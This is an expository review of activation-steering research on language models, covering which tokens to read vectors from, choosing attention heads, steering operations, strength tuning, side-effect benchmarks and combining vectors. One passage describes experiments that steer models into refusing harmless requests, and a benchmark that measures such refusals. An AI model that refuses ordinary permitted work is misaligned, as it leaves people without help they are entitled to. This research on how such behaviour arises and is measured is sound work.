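A chat template adds tokens at the end of a prompt, all of which can draw on the whole user message. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that it still matters a great deal which of these tokens a researcher reads.

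In one study, researchers used 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and areas of expertise. For each concept, they took 400 prompts asking for thoughts on a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts began with a prefix telling the model, for example, to play someone afraid of marriage. They computed a direction from the activations with and without the prefix, added it at every token and in nearly every layer, and asked the steered model five questions without the prefix. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept.

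In Llama 3.1 8B, the template ends with a marker that opens the speaker's label, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the label, and a line break. The table gives the steering success rate for each.

| Token read | Fears | Moods | All five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break (last prompt token) | 12.1 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
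| Chosen separately at each layer | 72.7 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

The last prompt token was not the best choice for any of the five classes. The best fixed token for fears was the worst for moods, so no single position suits every concept.

The bottom row comes from a rule that chooses a token separately at each layer. The prefix is what introduces the concept, so Davarmanesh and colleagues look for the token that pays most attention to it:

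$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_c} \ \sum_{j=1}^{P} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

$A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$ of prompt $p$ at layer $\ell$. For each of the four candidate tokens in $\mathcal{T}$, the rule sums the attention to the $P$ prefix tokens and takes the highest sum across the prefixed prompts $\mathcal{P}_c$. It then selects the candidate with the highest result. This is a heuristic, because information about the prefix can also reach a token indirectly, through other tokens that attended to the prefix at earlier layers.

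These figures come from the recursive feature machine, a nonlinear predictor from which the researchers extract the direction that most affects its predictions. Difference in means showed the same pattern for fears, with 72.5% at the opening marker and between 5.9% and 6.7% at the other three tokens. On this benchmark, difference in means with the attention rule averaged 74.4% over all classes, more than the more sophisticated recursive feature machine achieved at any fixed token.

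Attention can also be used to set how much each example counts when training the predictor. A prefix about fear of snakes changes the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to "What color is the sky?", but ordinary training labels both prompts 1. Replacing that label with the amount of attention to the prefix raised the average from 78.2% to 94.8%. All of these percentages use the best result for each question across several steering strengths, so they would probably be lower at one fixed strength.

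Other studies also found that the position matters, but they differ on which is best. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from averaging over all tokens than from using the last one, which is often punctuation and may carry little information about the language of the text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested ways to detect environmental, social and governance topics in text, without steering the model. The last token worked best for environmental topics, while the strongest activation across all tokens worked best for the other two.

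Zou and colleagues found that reading a model's activations at the word naming the concept can be more reliable than reading them at the last token. They asked Llama 2 chat models about the happiness in a scenario and added a misleading hint to some prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the hint reduced accuracy from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the token "happiness". On questions about science and truthfulness, the advantage depended on the model and on which part of the concept word they read.

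*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading activations at a fixed position often captured padding or an end-of-text token instead of the model's answer. The researchers had to set the position separately for each model, at the bracket that closes the answer choice.

### Choosing attention heads by their effect on long answers

The reading position determines which activations go into a vector, but a researcher must also decide which parts of the model to steer. *Inference-Time Intervention* used probes to choose attention heads, but a head can carry information about a behaviour without influencing what the model writes. A behaviour such as writing in verse is also spread over many tokens. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks heads by how much they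 change the probability of a whole answer.

Their method starts from two prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and the model's answer to each. They run the model on the prose prompt but replace the output $z$ of one head with its output on the verse prompt. Then they measure how far this favours the verse answer over the prose answer:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \log P\big(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}\big) - \log P\big(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}\big)$$

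Here $p$ is a prompt and $r$ an answer. The probabilities are for entire answers, so no single word has to stand for "verse". Repeating the test for every head is slow, but a gradient-based approximation scores all the heads with two forward passes and one backward pass. The researchers then steer only the highest-ranked heads. They compute a separate vector for every position in the prompt and apply it at that same position.

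The experiments covered three tasks, with 50 pairs of prompts per task, on models with 10 to 14 billion parameters from the SOLAR, OLMo and Qwen families. The first task was to make models refuse harmless requests, using pairs such as instructions to plant a bomb and to plant a flower. The second was to make feedback on a user's work more critical, and the third was to turn prose into verse. A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

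Steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by causal effect, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads, averaged over all models, tasks, steering methods, strengths and numbers of heads. For difference-in-means vectors alone, the advantage of choosing by causal effect was larger, with rates of 51%, 37% and 32% in the same order. Choosing heads by the gradient approximation also gave an overall rate of 40%. Heads chosen by probes sometimes worked better, however. When the researchers replaced head outputs with their average on verse prompts, two of the three models produced verse far more often with heads chosen by probes.

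On new datasets, the success rates were 10–30% for more critical feedback, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. Selecting heads carefully was not always necessary. On the original feedback prompts, steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time, and for some models and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect selection to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several concepts at once, but they did not test this.

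## How the direction is applied, how strongly, and at what cost

Suppose the steering vector from the small example, $v = (2,1)$, stands for politeness, and a model answering a customer's complaint computes the activation $h = (1,1)$ at some token. An engineer can use $v$ to change $h$ in several ways, which differ in how they treat the politeness already in $h$ and how they affect the length of $h$.

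### Four operations

The simplest operation is the addition already described, $h' = h + \alpha v$. At a strength of $\alpha = 0.5$, the new activation is (1,1) + (1,0.5) = (2,1.5). Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whether the model was about to be rude or was already polite.

To remove politeness, the engineer works out how much of $v$ the activation contains and subtracts it:

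$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Here $h \cdot v = 3$ and $v \cdot v = 5$, so the component of $h$ along $v$ is $0.6v = (1.2, 0.6)$. Subtracting it leaves (−0.2, 0.4), which is perpendicular to $v$. This operation has no strength to tune, but it only removes politeness and doesn't push the model towards rudeness. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-sided version that removes the component only where it is positive, so activations that already point away from the concept stay as they are.

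Setting the component to a fixed value combines removal and addition. The engineer takes out whatever the activation contains and puts in a chosen amount $c$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v + c\,v$$

One choice for $c$ is the average amount of $v$ in the positive examples, which is 1.3 in the small example. This moves (1,1) to (2.4,1.7). The positive example (3,1) already contains 1.4 of $v$, so it loses 0.1 of $v$ and becomes (2.8,0.9).

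Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do the same with a sparse autoencoder. They replace the value $z_f$ of one feature with a chosen number $\alpha$, convert the features back into an activation, and restore the part of the original that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction. If the feature was inactive, $z_f$ is zero and the edit is plain addition.

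Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, instead rotate the activation and keep its length constant. They choose a plane with two perpendicular axes of length one, $b_1$ along the steering vector and $b_2$ across it. They then split the activation into a part $h_P$ inside the plane and a part $h_\perp$ outside it, and turn only the inside part to a chosen angle $\theta$:

$$h' = h_\perp + \lVert h_P \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

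The small example has only two dimensions, so the plane is the whole space. Turning (1,1) to point along $v$ gives about (1.26,0.63).

| Operation on (1,1) | Result | Component along $v$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Add half of $v$ | (2, 1.5) | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| Remove the component | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Set it to the positives' average | (2.4, 1.7) | 2.91 | 2.94 |
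| Rotate onto $v$ | (1.26, 0.63) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The argument for rotation rests on a rescaling step that the earlier formulas for a layer omitted. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale an activation to a standard length before each attention and MLP step, so those steps depend on its direction and not on its length. After rescaling, adding a vector has the same effect as rotating the activation. In the example, adding half of $v$ moved the activation from (1,1), at 45 degrees, to (2,1.5), at about 37, a turn of about 8 degrees. Removing $v$ always turns the activation to 90 degrees from $v$. However, the residual stream keeps the extra length from addition, so whatever later layers add to it has a smaller relative effect.

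Rotation can only redistribute the part of an activation that already lies in the plane. If most of the activation lies outside the plane, even turning the in-plane part fully toward $v$ produces only a small component along $v$. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) makes the related criticism that, with a fixed plane, it is hard to reach a required alignment with the steering vector. Vu and Nguyen mainly tested refusal, which earlier research had linked to a single direction.

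Plain addition can still be the better choice. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that multiplying activations and projecting them onto subspaces both steered less well than addition in its setting.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

An edit at an early layer passes through many later layers that can build on it, but the model may not yet have computed the concept at that point. An edit near the last layer leaves few layers to turn the change into different text. Researchers therefore tend to steer in the middle layers. To avoid testing each layer in turn, Vu and Nguyen compute a candidate direction at two points in every layer, choose the one most similar to all the others, and use it throughout the model. They acknowledge that tuning by hand might give better results.

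A layer number can be misleading unless the model's total number of layers is also given. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steer two sizes of Gemma 2 at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers but 48% of the way through the larger model's 42.

The strength $\alpha$ is just as hard to interpret alone, because the size of an edit depends on three quantities:

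$$\text{relative size} = \frac{\alpha \lVert v \rVert}{\text{usual length of } h}$$

Activations usually get longer at later layers because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a vector of fixed length becomes smaller relative to them. If activations had length 20 at one layer and 100 at a later one, a vector of length 10 would be half as long as the activation at the first layer and a tenth as long at the second. Vu and Nguyen describe the growth as exponential, and Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, warn that it makes comparisons of activation size across layers unreliable.

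Steering strengths also differ between models. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) rescaled their vectors to length one for some experiments and set the strength at twice the vectors' average original length. This rule gave strengths of 30 at layer 16 and 58 at layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 4 and 8 for Llama 3.1 8B. A strength copied from Qwen to Llama would therefore be about seven times too large by this rule.

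Strengths also can't be compared across methods. Yang and colleagues searched strengths from 0.2 to 5 for difference in means, from 2 to 50 for one kind of trained vector, and up to 1,100 for another method.

### From no effect to broken text

At low strengths, a vector may change the probabilities without changing the text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is choosing between "Hi" and "Dear" to open an email, and the logit of "Dear" is 2 lower. If these are the only candidates, "Dear" has a probability of 12%. A formality vector raises the logit of "Dear" relative to that of "Hi" by 1 for each unit of strength. At a strength of 1, the probability of "Dear" is 27%, and a program that always picks the more likely token still writes "Hi". At a strength of 3, it is 73%, and the program writes "Dear".

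At very high strengths, the text stops depending on the prompt. As $\alpha$ grows, the direction of $h + \alpha v$ approaches that of $v$, whatever $h$ was. After rescaling, the next step in the model therefore receives almost the same input for every prompt. Feng and colleagues observed something similar when they steered single entries of an attention head's activation at strengths from 10 to 100,000. The predicted probabilities settled towards a fixed pattern, which differed between entries.

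The useful strengths lie between these extremes and have to be found by searching. Subbiah and colleagues tuned vectors for 36 writing styles, including formal tone, emojis and rhyme. For each style, they tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers and had the model answer five questions at each setting. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for style and for coherence. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, the researchers kept the one with the highest style score, then searched around it in steps of 0.1.

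For some styles, even the best settings left the style barely visible or the text incoherent. Qwen produced more incoherent text, while Llama more often missed the style. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone and informal tone were among the ten most effective vectors in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and tweet style were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues think that styles spread evenly over a text are easier to steer than those that matter only in certain places. Rhyme, for example, matters at the ends of lines, which a vector added equally at every token cannot single out.

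Weak steering sometimes improves abilities it does not target. Yang and colleagues found that some vectors, applied at low strength, slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Reversing the vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If any small disturbance could raise accuracy, the reversed vectors should have raised it too, so they attribute the gain to an overlap between the concept and the ability.

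### Steering against prompting and training

AXBENCH, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, combines its three ratings of an answer, for concept ($s_c$), relevance ($s_i$) and fluency ($s_f$), in one number. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

The combined score is a harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Suppose the concept is politeness and the question is about repotting a plant. A courteous and useful answer gets 2 on every scale and 2 overall. A courteous answer that hardly mentions plants gets 2 for politeness, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, which combine to 1.5. A string of "please" and "thank you" might get 2, 0 and 1, which combine to 0, although their ordinary average is 1. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into ruined text. A low average across answers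 can also come from many zeros and a few good answers.

Prompting scored 0.894 on this measure, far higher than the best steering vector, ReFT-r1, which scored 0.543. Difference in means and autoencoder features scored lower still. Fine-tuning also did better than most steering methods.

The benchmark's judge and its choice of models both affect how much these numbers can be trusted. In a check with five people, each rating 30 texts, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with one another's at 0.57. The judge is therefore only about as reliable as a single human rater, so its scores are not very reliable. The Gemma models had been trained to follow instructions, which Jørgensen and Hansen think may make the comparison with prompting unfair, though a developer choosing a method has no reason to ignore prompting's advantage.

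Saving memory is a weak argument for steering over prompting. Zhengxuan Wu (2025) estimates in *On representation steering* that in a conversation of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5% of the key-value cache, while a steering vector needs about 0.02% as much memory as the cache. The saving is a small share of the cache, and that share shrinks as conversations get longer.

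### What trained vectors have reached since

Many of the later improvements came from changing how researchers train the vector. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more probable when the vector is added, and the ordinary answer more probable when the component along the vector is removed. An earlier method of this type kept the steered model close to the original. RePS drops that restriction because steering often aims to produce text that the original model would be very unlikely to write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

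On Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS outperformed vectors trained simply to reproduce example texts, and it substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. Users can often get a model to ignore an instruction not to mention a concept, but RePS kept suppressing the concept despite such attempts.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) developed a steering method that imitates prompting. They generated an answer with a steering prompt, ran the model on the same answer without the prompt, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Their method, PSR, therefore trains a small gate alongside the vector to set the strength at each token, instead of adding the vector equally everywhere. A-PSR, the version that steers every layer, outperforms prompting on AXBENCH-style scores. When Yang and colleagues tested both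 on English instructions, A-PSR raised the combined score by 0.95 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 1.18 in the 9-billion one, compared with 0.84 and 1.03 for prompting.

Steering with autoencoders has also improved. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topics using the tags people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with these features came close to AXBENCH's result for low-rank adapters, though not to prompting. Better matching may not be the only reason, because the researchers also tuned the strength separately for each feature and used simpler labels, which helped prompting too. Their procedure also kept only the best-matching features, so the result doesn't show that an autoencoder can steer towards any topic a developer names. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

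### The October 2026 test of side effects

A high AXBENCH score leaves open whether the steered model can still do arithmetic or refuse a dangerous request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduces a suite of 15 measures, called SteerScope, to find out. One measures how clearly the concept appears. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency
- general knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics and obedience to exact formatting instructions
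- truthfulness and two forms of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The remaining three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training examples. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma 2 models. They used 500 concepts, or a subset of 50 for the resource-intensive tests.

The composite side effect is the average of eleven scores, one per side effect. Each score is the unsteered model's result minus the steered model's, divided by the range of the scale, with the sign reversed where lower is better. A value of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

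Any steering method that produced more of the concept than prompting did also had a larger composite side effect. At the strength with its best combined score, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. For most methods with an adjustable strength, side effects increased with the concept score.

Weighting eleven such different measures equally is arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. The result held in more than 99.8% of them. When they concentrated the weights on a few measures, it held in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

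The table gives results for some of the methods on the larger model, with 50 concepts and English instructions. Each entry is the change from the unsteered model on a scale of 0 to 2, with each method at its best single strength.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
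| Blunt fixed instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Linear probe | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by label | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Spherical Steering (rotation) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

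Difference in means reduced relevance almost as much as it increased the concept's presence. ReFT-r1 and RePS inserted the concept very effectively, but often made the response less relevant to the question. LoReFT, which edits only prompt tokens, reduced relevance less than either of them. The blunt instruction to include the concept even where it made no sense increased the concept's presence the most, but reduced relevance more than A-PSR did, so prompts can also make responses less relevant.

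Methods that train the edit generally had better trade-offs than methods that derive a direction from averages or other statistics. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because calculating an average puts no limit on how the vector will affect the text. Training, by contrast, uses feedback from actual answers.

The almost complete failure of Spherical Steering counts against the idea that preserving an activation's length is enough to make steering work, though Angular Steering was not tested. AUSteer, Feng and colleagues' method, steers only a few selected entries of an activation, and its result was also near zero. It had done well in their own tests, where Llama 2 7B Chat answered 70.5% of a set of yes/no questions correctly without steering, 73.7% with a whole attention head steered, and 74.5% with only one of that head's 128 entries steered. Switching an answer between "yes" and "no"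 is a much smaller change than making it mention a concept, which may explain why AUSteer did so little in the suite. The fixed choice of layer 20 may also have disadvantaged some methods.

Steering had worse side effects in other languages than in English. In the smaller model, difference in means added about as much of the concept to answers in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English (0.31). But the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. A developer who checked only whether the concept appeared would miss these larger losses. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare.

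Difference in means depends less on the amount of training data than A-PSR does, since A-PSR needs many examples to approach its full effect. But the full effect of difference in means is smaller. Even with only 24 examples per concept, A-PSR raised the larger model's combined score by 0.91, compared with 0.21 for difference in means.

### Combining several vectors

A user may want an email that is both formal and sharply critical. The obvious method is to add a vector for each trait, with its own strength:

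$$h' = h + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k v_k$$

Adding steering vectors together works as intended only if they are perpendicular. If the formality vector is (2, 1) and the criticism vector is (1, 2), their sum is (3, 3), which moves the activation 1.8 times as far along the formality direction as the formality vector alone. The engineer can correct this by removing the part of the criticism vector that lies along the formality direction, which leaves (−0.6, 1.2). Formality then moves by the right amount, but the result depends on which vector is adjusted. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* handles the overlap by calculating all the strengths together from the mix of values a person wants.

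Even when the vectors don't overlap, their sum can be too long. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 2, and the disturbance grows with each added trait. Their average has length 0.5, but each trait then gets only a quarter of the strength. *SYNC* (2026) describes earlier work using both approaches. One study found that a sum could preserve several behaviours, and another used averages to avoid moving the activation too far.

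Subbiah and colleagues compared five arrangements for steering with pairs of style vectors. The table shows how far each style's score fell on average, compared with steering for that style alone, and how coherent the text was, both on 100-point scales.

| Arrangement | Qwen: style lost | Qwen: coherence | Llama: style lost | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then summed | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
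| Each vector at its own layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of length-one vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average of length-one vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every arrangement reduced style by at least 15 points, even though the researchers had tuned each vector individually. The first three also lowered coherence below 75, the minimum each vector had met alone. Only averaging length-one vectors at layer 20 kept both models coherent with a moderate loss of style, but one trait was expressed more strongly than the other.

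The styles faded further when the researchers combined up to four vectors on requests for summaries and emails. With four, the styles were weak or absent in most arrangements. The text became more coherent as the researchers averaged more length-one vectors, which is consistent with each trait getting a smaller share of the strength. They conclude that the strength probably has to rise with the number of vectors, so a developer who adds a trait may have to retune the whole combination.

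## What intervening at the last token means

Besides the vector, the layer and the strength, an engineer has to choose which tokens to edit. Papers often cover this choice in half a sentence, and they use "the last token" to mean several different things.

### The set of edited tokens

We number the tokens from the start of the prompt and call the last prompt token's position $n$, so the answer begins at $n+1$. In "So long and thanks for", $n$ is 5. If the model continues with "all the fish", those words are tokens 6, 7 and 8. As before, steering adds $\alpha v$ to the activation of every token in a set $T$. Changing which positions we steer changes only $T$.

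| Tokens edited | $T$ | In the example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | $\{n\}$ | "for" | Prompt-only |
| Last $s$ prompt tokens | $\{n-s+1, \dots, n\}$ | "thanks for", if $s = 2$ | Prompt-only |
| All prompt tokens | $\{1, \dots, n\}$ | "So long and thanks for" | Prompt-only |
| All generated tokens | $\{n+1, n+2, \dots\}$ | "all the fish" | Full steering |
| Last prompt token and all generated tokens | $\{n, n+1, \dots\}$ | "for all the fish" | Full steering |
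| All tokens | $\{1, 2, \dots\}$ | The whole text | Full steering |

A last-token intervention in the strict sense has $T = \{n\}$.

Full steering can include or exclude token $n$. This matters because the model predicts "all" from the activation at "for", so editing only the generated tokens cannot change the first word of the answer. Panickssery and colleagues say they edit all token positions after the prompt and no others, which, taken literally, would leave the first answer token unaffected. But in their multiple-choice tests the vector changed the probability of the answer letter, so they must have edited the token from which the model predicts it. The letters are in brackets, so that token may be the opening bracket, counted as part of the answer.

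### What "last token" can refer to

Two programs can follow the rule "edit the last token" and still produce different text. With a key-value cache, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, and the last token in that pass is $n$. It then processes one new token per pass, and that token is always the last. A program that edits the last token in every pass therefore edits $n$, $n+1$, $n+2$ and so on, which is full steering. To edit only $n$, a program must turn the edit off after the prompt pass.

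Without a cache, the model recomputes the whole text for each new token. If a program edits the last token in every pass, only the newest token carries the edit, because the model recomputes the earlier ones without it. A single edit at $n$ would also be lost after the first new token unless the program repeated it at $n$ in every pass.

*Inference-Time Intervention* shows its edit in a diagram of the computation at the last token, but it repeats the edit for every next-token prediction, so $T$ is $\{n, n+1, \dots\}$. Later papers differ on which positions the method edits. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, say it changes everything the model generates after the prompt, while Turner and colleagues say it adds the vector at all sequence positions. Turner and colleagues' description fits the version that stores the shift as a bias, because a bias also acts on the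 prompt tokens.

Tan and colleagues add the vector at the last token, from which the model predicts an answer letter, and compare the logits of the two possible answers. The test ends before any later token exists, so $T = \{n\}$ and $T = \{n, n+1, \dots\}$ give the same score. A test like this can show that an edit changes a decision, but not whether its effect lasts through a written answer.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, also measure a single output. They end every input with a separator, such as the colon in "hello:", and train a vector that, when added at the colon, makes "bonjour" the next token. With a vector trained on ten examples, Llama 3 8B gave exactly the expected French word 79.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% without the vector or any examples. Their comparison with prompting is less informative because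 a prompt containing ten examples scored zero for exact matches on three of the four tasks, which may reflect a problem with the format of the answers.

Studies that use the same method can edit different tokens. Panickssery and colleagues, who introduced Contrastive Activation Addition, edit the whole answer. Tan and colleagues follow their method but edit one token, while *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) follows it but adds the vector at every token position.

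"Prefix" has two meanings. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* to mean the first few tokens of the prompt, and they call the last few the suffix. Their prompt-only vectors can edit both, for example the first two tokens and the last two. When they compared positions, their prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so an edit to eight tokens covered about half the prompt. They did not test the last prompt token alone.

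Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering edits a span of $k$ tokens, called the prefix, that starts at the last prompt token. With $k = 1$, the method edits only that token, and with $k = 5$ it also edits the first four tokens of the answer.

The set $T$ can depend on what the model writes. Cheng and colleagues use classifiers to check the answer after every new token. If the classifiers detect a deviation at token $j$, the program deletes the last $s$ tokens (ten in their experiments) and steers the model as it rewrites them and finishes the answer. $T$ is empty if no deviation is detected.

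### Where published methods read and write

The table lists the tokens whose activations produce each vector and the tokens to which the method adds it. In Activation Addition, $a$ is the position in the user's prompt where the edit starts, and $m$ is the length of the steering prompts. The method adds a separate difference vector at each of the $m$ positions starting at $a$, rather than one vector throughout.

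| Method | Where it reads | Where it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition, Turner and colleagues | Every token of two short steering prompts | $\{a, \dots, a+m-1\}$, near the start of the prompt |
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | Last token of question and answer | $\{n, n+1, \dots\}$, or all tokens if stored as a bias |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, Panickssery and colleagues | Answer letter | Tokens after the prompt |
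| Zou and colleagues | Last token for concepts, every response token for behaviours such as honesty | Not specified in their general formula |
| Tan and colleagues | Answer letter or word | $\{n\}$, with one output measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Nowhere, because they train the vector on outputs | $\{n\}$, a separator |
| Prompt-only vectors, Bao and colleagues | Nowhere, because they train the vector on outputs | First $p$ and last $s$ prompt tokens |
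| Prefix Steering, Zhu and Zhu | Last prompt token | $\{n, \dots, n+k-1\}$ |
| Cheng and colleagues | Last token of question and answer | $\{j-s+1, j-s+2, \dots\}$ after a deviation at $j$ |

### Why strength depends on position

An edit to one token can usually be much stronger than an edit to every token. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the strength at which most answers start to become incoherent, using difference-in-means vectors in two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

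| Tokens edited | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Breakdown begins at these strengths, so the largest usable strengths are probably somewhat lower. Gao and colleagues also limited answers to 32 tokens. In longer answers, damage from repeated edits could build up, and the strength limit for generated tokens might be lower.

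Comparing positions at equal strength is therefore misleading, because it doesn't test each one at its own best strength. At a strength of 5, steering all the prompt tokens already breaks most answers, while the edit at the last prompt token is at a tenth of its limit in Gemma and a sixteenth in Llama. An experimenter who tested only one strength might conclude at 5 that editing one token does very little, or at 50 in Gemma that steering the whole prompt ruins the text.

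A fair comparison tunes the strength separately for each choice of $T$. Gao and colleagues divide the range up to each limit into 25 steps. For each duration of steering, Zhu and Zhu pick the strength that gives the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a capability test. But for additive steering they try only four strengths, each ten times the one before, so the best strength for a given duration could easily lie between two of them.

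Attention explains part of the link between strength and position. If an engineer adds the same vector at strength $\lambda$ to every token in $T$, its contribution to a later token's weighted sum of values is proportional to $\lambda$ times their total attention weight. An edit of strength $\beta$ at a single token $j$ contributes in proportion to $\beta$ times that token's weight. Setting the two equal gives the matching strength that Zhu and Zhu derive:

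$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in T} a_i}{a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$ before any edit. As an invented example, suppose that "all" gives the five prompt tokens a total weight of 0.8, of which "for" receives 0.1. An edit to "for" alone would need eight times the strength of an edit to all five. If "for" received 0.4, it would need only twice the strength. Because the weights differ between attention heads and between later tokens, there is no fixed conversion between the number of edited tokens and the strength.

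The formula is exact only if the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged, but in practice the edit also changes the keys, which affect those weights. Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 by comparing steering over 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 with steering one token at various strengths. The strength the formula predicted gave the smallest average difference in attention output of any they tried. They caution that this strength may not be the best for controlling behaviour, since matching full steering may also reproduce the damage it causes.

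Gao and colleagues found that their models tolerated the same steering strength at up to 32 generated tokens as at a single prompt token, but far less across the whole prompt. The number of edited tokens therefore can't fully explain the limits on strength. Editing the whole prompt may lower the limit because it distorts the model's representation of the question.

The best vector may also depend on $T$. Bao and colleagues found that the best direction for steering all tokens differs from the best direction for steering a few prompt tokens, and warn against simply moving a vector from one use to the other. They train the direction and strength together for the tokens they plan to edit, so they don't have to search for a strength afterwards. Zhu and Zhu, however, use the same difference-in-means direction for one token as for full steering and retune only the strength.

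### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Gao and colleagues needed these limits to test a hypothesis about why a vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. In an idealised version of the linear representation hypothesis, independent concepts have perpendicular directions, so an engineer could change one concept without affecting the others. But a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap.

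Suppose the model has the activation $r$ on some prompt, and would write a fluent answer containing the desired concept if the activation were $r_c$. The ideal edit for this prompt is $r_c - r$, and Gao and colleagues call its direction the central axis. An ordinary steering vector is an average over many prompts, so it usually points slightly away from the axis of any particular prompt. For example, if the axis were (1,0), the vector (2,1) would have 2 units along it and 1 unit perpendicular to it.

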